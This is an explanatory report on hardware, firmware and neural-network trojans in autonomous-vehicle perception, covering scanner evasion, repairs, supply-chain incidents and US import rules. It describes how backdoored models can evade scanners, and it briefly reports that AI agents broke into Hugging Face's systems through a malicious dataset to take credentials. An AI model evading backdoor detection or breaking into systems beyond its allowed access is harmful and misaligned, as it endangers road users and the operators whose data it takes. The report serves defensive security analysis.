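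However, an attacker can also study the scanner. In TrojAI, NIST kept the test models secret so that the teams could not tune their scanners to them, but a real attacker with a copy of the scanner could tune the backdoor to evade it. The simplest way is to keep training new models until one passes. If the scanner catches 94% of backdoored models and its misses are random across training runs, the attacker needs about 17 attempts on average, which is practical for a small model but requires a lot of compute for a large one.

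Attackers also have more deliberate ways to evade detection. The Indiana team developed GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that trigger inversion no longer finds it, and they report that the backdoor still works. An attacker can also accept a less reliable backdoor. One that works half the time may be enough if the trigger stands beside a busy road. The programme tested less reliable backdoors only on language models, with mixed results. In a question-answering task, the scanners' AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In another task, four scanners that had scored perfectly were tested on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst scanner dropped to about the level of guessing.

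Scanners can be unreliable on unfamiliar models even without a clever attacker. Reese and colleagues found that many scanners handled new network structures but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate. A carmaker would need to calibrate a scanner on its own models, including some it had backdoored itself.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can assume that every model might contain one and try to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. The noise destroys triggers that depend on tiny changes to the input. Their proof that this works requires the defender to know a limit on how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and enough noise to stop that might also hide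 a pedestrian. A little further training does not reliably help either, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

TrojAI later tested such repairs. One method, from the research institute SRI, trains a second network to correct the values inside the suspect model as it processes an image. SRI trained this network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 reference images for comparison. In the contest, triggers succeeded only 7% of the time, and clean models still classified 98% of clean images correctly. Deleting selected weights, a common and simpler repair, left triggers working 24% of the time and cut clean models' accuracy to 51%.

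Another version of the SRI method refuses to answer when an image looks suspicious. With this version, clean models gave correct answers for only 91% of clean images. At ten frames a second, the extra seven points would mean losing about two frames every three seconds. A tracker could fill those gaps, but a refusal gives the planner no information about a pedestrian carrying something that resembles a trigger.

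The correcting network also depends on suitable reference images. In a related test, triggers succeeded in 18% of cases when the reference images came from the same kind of data and in 29% when they came from elsewhere. All these models classified signs, so the method would have to handle many objects at once before it could protect a car's object detector. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current repair can guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

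The table shows what an inspector needs for each method.

| Method | Clean data | Access to the model's weights | Reference for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | No | No | No, only the expected outputs |
| Chip imaging | No | No | Layout file |
| Comparison with a trusted chip | No | No | Trusted chip |
| Weight analysis | No | Yes, and ideally similar models of known status | No |
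| ODSCAN | A few images | Yes | No |
| SRI's correction | Up to 300 images | Yes | No |
| Random noise | No | No | No |

### Signing, secure boot and attestation

None of these methods checks a sensor's firmware, where the LiDAR malware was hidden. Manufacturers rely mainly on cryptography to secure firmware, and three protections are easy to confuse with one another.

In code signing, the maker of a program uses a secret key to compute a signature from the firmware file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since.

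Secure boot verifies a device's software whenever the device starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite verifies the next piece of software before running it, and each piece verifies the one after it. This establishes that the device started with approved code, but not that the code has remained unchanged in memory since then.

Attestation lets another computer check the device's code. That computer sends a fresh random number, and the device returns a signed message containing the number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its code. The random number prevents the device from resending an old message.

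Hallyburton and Pajic identify three gaps in how these protections work for sensors:

- **Uneven use.** A self-driving car's main computer usually has a verified boot process, but its sensors may not check signatures at all. If a sensor also sends no attestation report, the main computer has to take its data on trust.
- **Insertion before signing.** If someone at a firmware supplier adds malicious code before the maker signs the file, the signature will be valid. Stealing the signing key has the same effect.
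- **Data outside the signed file.** A signature usually covers the main firmware but not the calibration tables, settings and maintenance functions that technicians can change later.

A calibration table can do damage without containing any code. An error of one degree in the elevation listed for a LiDAR beam raises or lowers a point 30 metres away by about half a metre, which is enough to make a patch of road look like an obstacle. A routine check would probably find a permanent error of this kind, because no trigger hides it.

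Attesting a sensor while it is running would address the uneven checks, and could cover calibration data if the fingerprint included them. Hallyburton and Pajic say such attestation is not yet standard. They expect it to make attacks harder but do not measure how much it slows a sensor down. The delay could matter because the Velodyne sensor described earlier sends a datagram about every 0.6 milliseconds. If computing the fingerprint took, say, half a second, the sensor would have to send nearly 900 datagrams on time while doing so.

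Attestation is less effective against malicious code that a supplier inserts before signing. The main computer compares the fingerprint with an expected value, and if the same supplier provides that value, it will match the malicious version. A Trojan in the sensor's chip could also leave the fingerprint unchanged, since it covers only the code. To find malicious code inserted before signing, someone outside the supplier would have to review the source code, build the firmware from it and check that the result matches the firmware on the sensor.

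## Records from real vehicles and software supply chains

A self-driving car's perception system contains parts from many suppliers, and a Trojan could enter through any of them. Attackers have put malicious code into some of the software that perception engineers use. The examples so far in chips and sensor firmware are Trojans that researchers planted.

### Routes into a perception system

Hallyburton and Pajic describe three ways an attacker could compromise a LiDAR. A parts supplier or contract manufacturer could add malicious code while making the sensor, a compromised update could deliver it later, or someone could change the calibration and configuration files that technicians edit in the field. They say the company building the self-driving system rarely inspects a sensor's firmware, which is proprietary and often comes from an outside vendor, while steering and braking controls get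 much closer attention. They argue this from earlier research rather than a survey of carmakers, so practice may vary.

The perception models add more routes for a trojan to get in because they depend on training data, downloaded software and build tools. The table gives the closest example for each route.

| Route | Who could insert a change | Who would normally check | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
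| Chips | Designers, contractors and factories | The chip maker | The accelerator Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built |
| Sensor firmware | The sensor maker's staff or an outside vendor | The sensor maker | The LiDAR malware that Hallyburton and Pajic built with the maker's help |
| Over-the-air updates | The manufacturer, the update platform's operator, or a thief with the signing key | The vehicle, by checking the signature | Remote access and platform flaws in a Norwegian bus test, but no malicious update |
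| Calibration files | Technicians and anyone else with maintenance tools | The workshop or the carmaker | Hallyburton and Pajic's argument, without a test |
| Open-source packages | Maintainers, or someone who steals their credentials | Users and security researchers | Ultralytics in 2024, PyTorch Lightning in 2026 |
| Training data and labels | Dataset publishers and labelling staff | The carmaker's data reviewers | Backdoor experiments, and a dataset that ran malicious code at Hugging Face in 2026 |
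| Pretrained weights | Whoever trains or uploads the model | The hosting site and the team that downloads the model | Malicious uploads to model-sharing sites |
| Build tools | Tool suppliers, or someone who breaks into the build system | The engineers who run the build | Ultralytics in 2024, LiteLLM in 2026 |

For several attack routes, a malicious change would come through the same company that would check for it. A sensor maker can catch one dishonest engineer by having a colleague review the code, but that review doesn't protect a carmaker relying on it if the attacker controls the review too.

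Open-source packages have the clearest records, because the sites that distribute them log each release and anyone can download and compare the files. A sensor maker that found a Trojan in its own firmware could investigate privately, so the number of known cases doesn't show which route attackers use most.

### The Ultralytics compromise

Ultralytics publishes the YOLO11 object detector and a Python package for training and running it. The package had 61 million downloads by December 2024, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). Between 4 and 7 December, four malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* lists when each version appeared and was removed.

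| Version | Time available | How the malicious code got in | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 12 h 24 min | Through the build system | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 1 h | Through the build system | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload to PyPI | Sent out system settings and file names |
| 8.3.46 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload to PyPI | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux computers |

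Because the last two versions overlapped, at least one malicious version was available for almost 22 hours in total.

The attacker added the miner to the first two versions without changing the project's public source code. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker had corrupted a cache, a store of files that the automated build reused, so the build itself added the miner. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the public security advisory, confirms that the miner was in the released package but not in the public code, so a developer could not have found it by reading that code. Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, started the second release himself about three and a half hours after the first malicious version was taken down, and it also contained the miner.

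The attacker released the last two malicious versions using an access token that Ultralytics had failed to revoke. The project had released two clean versions between the earlier malicious ones and these, so fixing the build had not ended the attacker's access.

Users noticed the first version mainly because of its side effects. Within three hours, Google Colab, a service for running Python code online, had blocked a user's account for cryptocurrency mining. The next morning, one user reported that the package differed from the public code, and another reported that it was using the processor at full capacity. A Trojan that altered a detector's output only when a trigger appeared would have used almost no extra computing power, so of these three warnings, only the difference from the public code would have remained.

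Signed build records, which PyPI calls attestations, did not stop the attack, but they helped investigators trace it to the project's build process. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that Jocher said the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security company that helped develop the attestations, replied that the records were valid and correctly showed that the first two versions came from the project's own build process. The later versions had no attestations. This made them look suspicious, but most software lacked attestations at the time, and only about 9% of the most-downloaded packages had them.

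The compromise spread quickly to other projects' build systems. Schulz and colleagues recovered the first messages that version 8.3.45 had sent to the attacker. Their counts are consistent with about 100 separate runs within two and a half minutes of the release, 94 of them on GitHub's automated build service. Some of the earliest runs could have been the attacker's own tests. Build systems are more useful than personal computers to an attacker who wants to reach other companies' products, because they often hold the credentials for publishing software.

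None of these accounts identifies a carmaker among the victims. The malicious code ran whenever someone used the affected part of the package. Because it had no hidden trigger, it was malware but not a Trojan in the strict sense. The case is relevant to perception because the attacker put the first miner in the code that loads the object detector. With the same access, the attacker could have changed the boxes that the detector returned.

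The attack did not involve a backdoored model. Scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious, but Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms caused by an ordinary function call in the model files.

### Package and model-site compromises in 2026

The 2026 compromise closest to perception work affected PyTorch Lightning, a framework for organising neural network training. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers report that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. They published the advisory on 30 April and, as of their last update on 12 May, did not know how the attacker had got in.

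The maintainers told users to replace all their credentials and rebuild affected systems from a known clean state. Removing the package would not be enough, because a stolen credential keeps working until someone revokes it. If that credential gave access to a carmaker's training server, the attacker could return weeks later and alter labels or weights, and an investigator who then examined the training software would find a clean copy.

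LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, has no role in perception, but attackers compromised it twice in 2026 through the tools around it. In March, they did so through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed an access token, and malicious versions of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx, then collected credentials and files from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were unaffected because it pinned its components to specific versions.

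LiteLLM tightened its security after March, but a second attack succeeded on 21 October, when its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that hackers used compromised GitHub access tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval gives little protection against an attacker who can also act as the approver.

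Training data can carry malicious code too. In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face's internal systems using a dataset that ran code on the computer processing it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face said an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, and OpenAI later found its own agents were probably responsible.

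Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages were clean. The incident therefore shows that a dataset can give an attacker access to a computer, but not that anyone used this access to plant a backdoor in a model. A carmaker that reviewed only images and labels could miss this kind of attack, because the harmful part is in the instructions for loading the data.

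Other attackers upload malicious files and wait for someone to download them. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for add-ons to AI agents. Some of them "open backdoors", but these appear to give the attacker access to the victim's computer rather than being backdoors in a trained model.

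The attackers in these 2026 cases obtained credentials, computing power or internal data. None of the accounts describes an attempt to make a perception model misjudge a scene. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can get into the software supply chain, but they do little to show that anyone wants to use it to attack cars.

### Getting into Tesla's driving computer

Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of a security conference talk, describes how researchers at TU Berlin gained full control of the operating system on a production Tesla Autopilot computer. They could then extract its software, user data and a key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

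In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the newer version of the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023 and found no new protection against it. Tesla encrypts its neural networks' weights and decrypts them only in protected memory, but the paper lists the weight encryption key among the things an attacker can extract. The more fundamental keys built into the chip appeared to be safe.

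This matters for the chip and memory attacks that require a model's weights, such as the one by Warnecke and colleagues. The Tesla research suggests that a skilled team with one car's computer could extract the weights. To carry out the Warnecke attack, the team would still need the planted circuit and a way to send new weights to it.

The attack requires working on the computer's circuit board, so it can't be used to take over a passing car. Neither presentation describes a Trojan in Tesla's software. The researchers were looking for a way into the computer, and searching its software for hidden malicious functions would be a much larger job.

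Their access could also help investigators. According to the conference summary, the protections that keep Tesla's software from competitors also prevent outsiders from reading camera recordings and other sensor data that could help explain a crash. Kühnapfel and colleagues list forensic investigation among the uses of their work and warn that the opportunity for independent analysis is closing. Protecting the weights better against theft also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check what a car is running.

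### Inspecting a delivered bus

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses, a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says the tests took place inside a mountain. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the site was a disused mine, which kept out mobile signals and other interference.

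Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could send out camera images and whether someone could interfere with the buses remotely. It ruled out image transmission because the cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, and Ruter took little further interest in it.

Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and it could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, and the provider fixed them after the experts reported them.

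Some press coverage went beyond what Ruter found. For example, electrive quotes a German outlet's claim that someone in China could remotely control and stop 850 Yutong buses in Norway. Ruter had shown that the manufacturer had a connection it could theoretically misuse, but did not report that Yutong had ever used it to stop a bus. Being able to cut a bus's power is also much more limited than being able to steer or drive it remotely.

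In response, the operator, Ruter, planned stricter security requirements and more protection against hacking, Fortune (2025) reported. Ruter considered the Yutong bus easy to isolate because only one link connected its critical functions to the outside world. Ruter also began introducing a way to delay updates and examine them before they reached the bus.

Delaying an update gives the operator time to compare it with earlier versions or ask the manufacturer about unexpected changes. But a small malicious change in a large compiled program would still be hard to recognise, and delay would not help against a Trojan that was already in the bus when it was delivered.

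Ruter did not report a planted Trojan, or say that it had analysed the firmware or chips for one. The test examined how the buses communicated, so it cannot rule out dormant code in a component that does not communicate. The buses were not self-driving, and Ruter compared their functions to those of a 2016 car. It expected the risk to grow as buses gained more driver assistance and autonomy.

### A vulnerability, remote access or a Trojan

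News reports about vehicle security often confuse three findings. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually accidental, that someone could exploit. Legitimate remote access is a function that the manufacturer built for a stated purpose, such as updates. A Trojan is hardware or software that someone has deliberately hidden to cause harm.

The Tesla research found a vulnerability. The Norwegian test found remote access in the bus and vulnerabilities in the update platform. The LiDAR malware is a Trojan, but the researchers planted it themselves in a controlled test.

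Vulnerabilities, remote access and Trojans also require different evidence. A researcher can demonstrate a vulnerability by exploiting it under controlled conditions. Remote access often shows up in network traffic, and the manufacturer may openly confirm it. An investigator who suspects a Trojan needs to find the hidden code, circuit or model change and show that a trigger activates it. The investigator also needs some reason to think it is malicious, because an undocumented test function can look much the same in compiled code. Kühnapfel and colleagues mention rumours of hidden features in Autopilot as one reason for studying it, but a secret feature that the manufacturer added for its own use would not by itself be a Trojan.

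Either a vulnerability or remote access could still help an attacker insert a Trojan. An attacker who took over Yutong's update service could try to send malicious firmware through the connection that Ruter found, though the connection is not evidence that anyone has done so.

### What the absence of a known case can show

None of the incidents above put a Trojan into the perception system of a vehicle on the road. They did not come from a systematic search of recalls, crash reports and security advisories, so someone may have confirmed such a Trojan elsewhere.

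Even a thorough search that found nothing would be hard to interpret. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that such a Trojan exists, and $d$ the chance that someone would have found and reported it by now. If no report exists, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose $p$, the prior probability of a Trojan, is 10%. If the chance $d$ that investigators would have found and reported it is 90%, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If $d$ is 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. Nobody has measured $d$ for sensor firmware, but Hallyburton and Pajic say that malware inside sensors has received little attention because engineers normally trust sensors as sources of measurements, which suggests that $d$ is low.

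The quick discoveries in the package cases do not show that the chance of detecting an attack is high. Cryptocurrency miners are easier to notice because they use a lot of computing power, and anyone can inspect a public package. The discovery times also come only from attacks that were found, so a quieter attack that succeeded would be missing from the record.

A Trojan that activated by accident might not stand out either. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100,000 drives for an hour a day and brakes for no good reason once every 1,000 hours on average. The fleet would make about 100 false stops a day, and if they occurred independently, that number would typically vary by about 10. A Trojan that caused one more false stop a day would be hidden by this variation. Over a year, it would add 365 stops to about 36,500. That is roughly twice the expected random variation, but engineers could notice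 it only if they already knew the normal rate very precisely.

Records from real vehicles are better evidence about Trojans that cause frequent or unusual failures. If a malicious update made hundreds of cars brake at the same moment, engineers could investigate the time and software version the cases had in common, whereas a Trojan intended for a single vehicle might leave only one crash to examine.

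To find the cause of that crash, investigators would need to look beyond the car's ordinary recordings. If a LiDAR Trojan had hidden an obstacle, the car's log would show only a correctly formatted point cloud with the obstacle missing. A camera recording might show the obstacle, but a sensor fault could also explain the mismatch. Investigators would have to preserve the LiDAR, read its firmware and compare it with a copy known to be clean. Even this would miss a Trojan in the chip, or a change in memory that disappeared when the power went off.

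The absence of known cases would be stronger evidence if sensors were routinely inspected. If inspectors examined 300 randomly chosen sensors from a fleet and found no Trojan, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet's sensors had one, provided the inspection detected every Trojan. If it missed half of them, the limit would rise to about 2%. Such a sample could be much more convincing in ruling out malicious firmware across a whole production run than in ruling out a Trojan in one selected car.

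## Government assessments, import rules and security standards

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department banned some car software and communications hardware linked to China or Russia. Its Connected Vehicle Rule covers part of the software that a self-driving car uses to perceive its surroundings, but the department deliberately left out LiDARs and their firmware.

### The risk the Commerce Department alleges

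The department's Bureau of Industry and Security gives the reasons for the rule in its official notice, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). Its two main concerns are that companies under Chinese or Russian control could send data about drivers and infrastructure abroad, or could let those governments manipulate cars remotely.

The bureau lists threats to automated driving much like those in the experiments, including manipulated sensors that create phantom objects, poisoned data and tampering with sensor fusion. It notes that no single line of code determines how a neural network responds to a given scene. A carmaker that buys a driving system probably doesn't know everything the supplier trained it on.

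Most of the evidence concerns what the Chinese and Russian governments can do. Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services and often forbids them to reveal the request. Companies must also report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before fixing them. The Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon has hidden in the networks of US infrastructure, apparently to prepare for later attacks. Russian intelligence put malware into an update from the software company SolarWinds, which affected more than 18,000 users.

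The nearest precedent for a planted Trojan comes from a 2018 Georgetown study of electronics sold with malware already installed. The bureau's main automotive example is weaker. Researchers broke into a car's communications system by disturbing a processor's voltage, but they exploited a vulnerability, not something hidden in the car beforehand.

In its risk assessment, the bureau cites no Trojan found in a vehicle and concedes that many of the risks are "forward-looking". One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The bureau replied that the strategic benefit might outweigh the harm. Volt Typhoon supports the bureau's argument to some extent, since it suggests that a government may prepare an attack years in advance. But breaking into a power company's network is different from persuading a sensor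 maker to sabotage its own product, because discovery could ruin the sensor maker.

### Which parts the rule covers

The regulation, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), covers two systems. A vehicle connectivity system handles radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An automated driving system can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (levels 3 to 5 on SAE International's driving automation scale). The rule restricts both hardware and software for connectivity, but only software for automated driving.

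The software ban applies from model year 2027. The hardware ban applies from model year 2030, or from 1 January 2029 for hardware that isn't tied to a model year. The table shows how the definitions apply to parts with a Chinese or Russian supplier.

| Part | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular modem | Yes, from model year 2030 | It is connectivity hardware |
| Object detector in a self-driving car | Yes, from model year 2027 | It runs on the main processor and directly enables automated driving |
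| Object detector used only for driver assistance | No | The system cannot perform the entire driving task |
| LiDAR, radar or camera used only for sensing | No | The rule excludes sensing from connectivity and does not restrict automated-driving hardware |
| Firmware inside a LiDAR | No | The definition of covered software excludes firmware |
| Accelerator chip used only for automated driving | No | It is automated-driving hardware |
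| Open-source package without private changes | No | The definition of covered software excludes it |

Whether code counts as firmware depends partly on where it runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security says code that runs on a small peripheral processor is unlikely to count as application software, but a device driver in the main computer's operating system counts as middleware, which the rule covers. A carmaker could therefore buy a Chinese LiDAR with its firmware, but for a self-driving car it would probably need a different supplier for the software that reads the LiDAR's data on the main computer.

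The firmware exclusion matters less for a Chinese modem, because the hardware ban will keep out the whole device. Neither ban applies to a LiDAR.

The rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms). It would not apply to a full-size bus like the one Ruter inspected, or to a heavy self-driving truck. The bureau called the risks in commercial vehicles grave and said it would propose a separate rule for them.

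### Why LiDAR was left out

Several commenters wanted the bureau to ban Chinese LiDAR hardware and its control and perception software. The bureau agreed that the spread of such sensors through infrastructure might threaten national security. However, it argued that sensors rarely have their own connection to the outside world, and that a ban covering so many different supply chains would cost too much for the security it added. It kept the option of regulating sensors later.

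This reasoning works well for spying, because a LiDAR without a radio has to send its data out through another part of the car, and controlling the modem and its software makes that harder. It works less well for a Trojan that changes what the car perceives. The LiDAR malware that Hallyburton and Pajic planted needed no network, so a car with an entirely American communications system would be just as exposed to it.

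The LiDAR exclusion was still in the regulation in July 2026. President Trump ordered a review of the rule in January 2025, including whether such controls should be expanded, according to *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent.

Other US measures deal with Chinese LiDAR more directly. The Defense Department put Hesai, a large Chinese LiDAR maker, on its list of Chinese military companies in 2024, and a defence law bars the department from buying or operating Chinese LiDARs from mid-2026. Neither measure stops private carmakers from using Chinese LiDARs.

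Hesai denies having military ties and challenged the listing in court. It also says its sensors do not store data or connect to wireless networks. If that is correct, it is a good answer to the charge of spying, but the firmware might still be able to alter a point cloud. The same is true of every LiDAR maker's firmware. American manufacturers compete with Hesai, so they have a commercial interest in a ban as well as a possible security argument for one.

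When the Commerce Department proposed the vehicle rule in 2024, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies.

### Chinese-controlled carmakers and Polestar

A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control faces a broader ban. From model year 2027, it may not sell cars with connectivity hardware or covered software in the United States, even if every supplier is American. It also may not use self-driving cars to offer commercial services there, such as robotaxi rides.

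Polestar is the clearest example because the Chinese group Geely controls it. To comply, Polestar would need a specific authorisation, which permits an otherwise banned transaction, even if it built cars in the United States or replaced Chinese software.

The bureau reviews these applications case by case, normally within 90 days. It may consider how well the applicant can keep the Chinese or Russian government away from the product, and it can require outside audits or software validation. It does not publish its decisions, so the public may learn about an authorisation only if the company announces it. Outsiders cannot judge whether the bureau demanded a serious technical inspection or accepted written assurances.

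### What a declaration verifies

Most carmakers file a declaration of conformity and do not need an authorisation. In the declaration, they certify that no prohibited company designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the covered software. They must file it at least 60 days before the first sale or import of a model year, and they can be penalised for a knowingly false statement. They do not have to file if no foreign person has an interest in the software.

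The carmaker must keep records of the author, supplier, component and date of each proprietary addition to the software. These could help an investigator trace a Trojan once someone has found it, but they would not reveal it beforehand, because a component with a Trojan has the same name and supplier as a clean one.

The bureau first proposed that companies submit a full list of components. After they complained about the burden and about revealing trade secrets, it let them keep the records and provide them on request. A supplier may also send confidential documents to the bureau without showing them to the carmaker. This protects the supplier's business, but a carmaker can then certify software based on documents its engineers have never read.

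The eCFR text requires "due diligence" but lets the carmaker decide whether to hire an outside assessor. The bureau may choose to verify a declaration. Even a thorough check of this kind would establish only where the code came from, and an inspector could complete it without running the code.

A software update alone does not require a new declaration, unless the carmaker discovers an error that could mislead the bureau about the software's source. An update from an approved supplier could therefore introduce a Trojan without making the declaration inaccurate.

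### Old code and open-source code

The bureau also exempted software components supplied before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to a foreign adversary maintains or changes them after that date. Carmakers had argued that they couldn't trace everyone who had contributed to code written over many years. The bureau wanted to give them time to buy the rights to Chinese code and take over its maintenance.

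This exemption is reasonable if the main concern is a supplier with continuing access, but a Trojan doesn't need continuing access. If someone had hidden one in the code in 2025, the carmaker would have acquired it along with the code, and the exemption would apply as long as no prohibited company worked on it again. The carmaker could at least review the source code, which most buyers can't do.

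The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on the transparency of open-source software to expose malicious changes. The Ultralytics compromise shows a weakness in this approach, because the released package contained malicious code that was not in the public source code.

Open-source status is harder to judge for a trained model. The bureau added the condition that source code be available "in its entirety" partly because AI developers use the term "open source" loosely. A Chinese detector published with its weights but without its complete source code would probably not qualify for the exemption. Even a complete release would not make a backdoor in the weights easy to see.

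### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Congress may soon turn the restrictions into a broader and longer-lasting law. In early December 2026, leading sponsors from both parties announced that the House and Senate had agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the bill would prohibit the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China.

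IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) reports that the ban would start to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill includes compliance certificates and civil penalties. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that the ban would last until at least 2042 and that the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time. As of 3 December, the bill was not yet law. The House expected to vote the following week under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Trump, who would have to sign the bill, had invited Chinese companies to build cars in the United States.

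The sponsors' announcement doesn't make clear whether the ban would cover LiDAR. It refers to "hardware", but the existing rule also restricts hardware and still exempts sensors, so LiDAR's status would depend on how the final law defines the word.

Much of the argument in Congress has been about ownership. Li's (2026) *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* reports that in July Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial changes before it could become law. The committee's version would have banned sales by companies more than 15% Chinese-owned. Ecoloauto's *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l’interdiction* reports that the December agreement sets the limit at 20% until 2029 and 15% from 2030. Mercedes-Benz, which is slightly less than 20% Chinese-owned, could keep selling for now but might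 need an exemption later.

These percentages roughly measure influence over a company, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about its code. A Mercedes would contain the same sensor firmware whether Chinese investors held 14% of the company or 19%. A limit on ownership makes more sense as protection against a shareholder who gradually gains control, or as trade policy.

The bill's sponsors are open about their trade motive. Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices", but he also wants to protect American manufacturers from Chinese competition. Representative Debbie Dingell's case is mainly about subsidies, labour practices and jobs. Unions and parts suppliers support the bill, and they would gain from less competition whether or not Chinese parts contain anything malicious.

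Established carmakers have mostly accepted the aim of the restrictions but disputed the details. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for clearer definitions in its 2024 comments on the Commerce Department's proposal. Ecoloauto reports that the group now says the bill addresses security risks and unfair Chinese practices. The technology trade group CTA warned in its own comments that some hardware importers might not have enough time to check their suppliers and find alternatives before model year 2030.

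### Security standards for suppliers, updates and tests

International vehicle standards apply to a car's design, regardless of which country its parts come from. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new car models in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. The United States doesn't apply it because carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. It must test its protections before a model goes on sale, and the approval authority or a technical service checks a sample of those protections on a vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, which would cover a Trojan. But the listed countermeasure is to follow good cybersecurity practice in development,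 which a carmaker can do without examining a finished sensor's firmware.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires carmakers to track software versions, assess whether an update affects approved functions, and protect the update's authenticity and integrity. These duties make it harder for an outsider to install a forged update, but they offer little protection against malicious code inserted before the update is signed.

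Many companies use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to organise their security work. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, rate the risk and choose protections to match. The carmaker and supplier agree in writing who is responsible for each task. A carmaker could use that agreement to demand a review of the source code, but the standard does not require the supplier to provide one. It also leaves the companies to choose tests that suit the risk, such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product.

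China has two mandatory standards, GB 44495-2024 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates, which have applied to new models since January 2026. They resemble the two UN regulations, but GB 44495 contains more specific technical requirements and tests, such as those for a car's external connections and communications.

None of these regulations or standards specifically requires a search for dormant malicious functions or an independent inspection of a sensor's firmware. Their tests mostly check whether known protections work, so a LiDAR with a dormant Trojan could pass them. A carmaker concerned about compromised parts could add a firmware inspection, but it could satisfy the authority without one.

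Some companies wanted the US rule to rely more on these standards. They suggested using a risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434 to identify the problem code, so that a carmaker could fix it instead of replacing all the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided that compliance with the standard was not enough by itself. When a company applies for an authorisation, the Bureau will consider the standard and Regulation 155, together with measures such as audits and limits on who controls the company.

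### Origin rules and the planted LiDAR

Hallyburton and Pajic planted their Trojan in a LiDAR from Ouster, an American company, so the attack does not depend on the manufacturer being Chinese or Russian. Even if the Connected Vehicle Rule had covered LiDAR firmware, it would not have barred this sensor.

The bureau cites the example of SolarWinds, an American company whose software Russian intelligence compromised from outside. A ban on Russian suppliers would not have stopped the malicious update from reaching its customers. The rule also does not treat software as Chinese or Russian just because of an employee's citizenship. This avoids discriminating against individuals, but it means the rule does not protect against a dishonest employee at an approved company.

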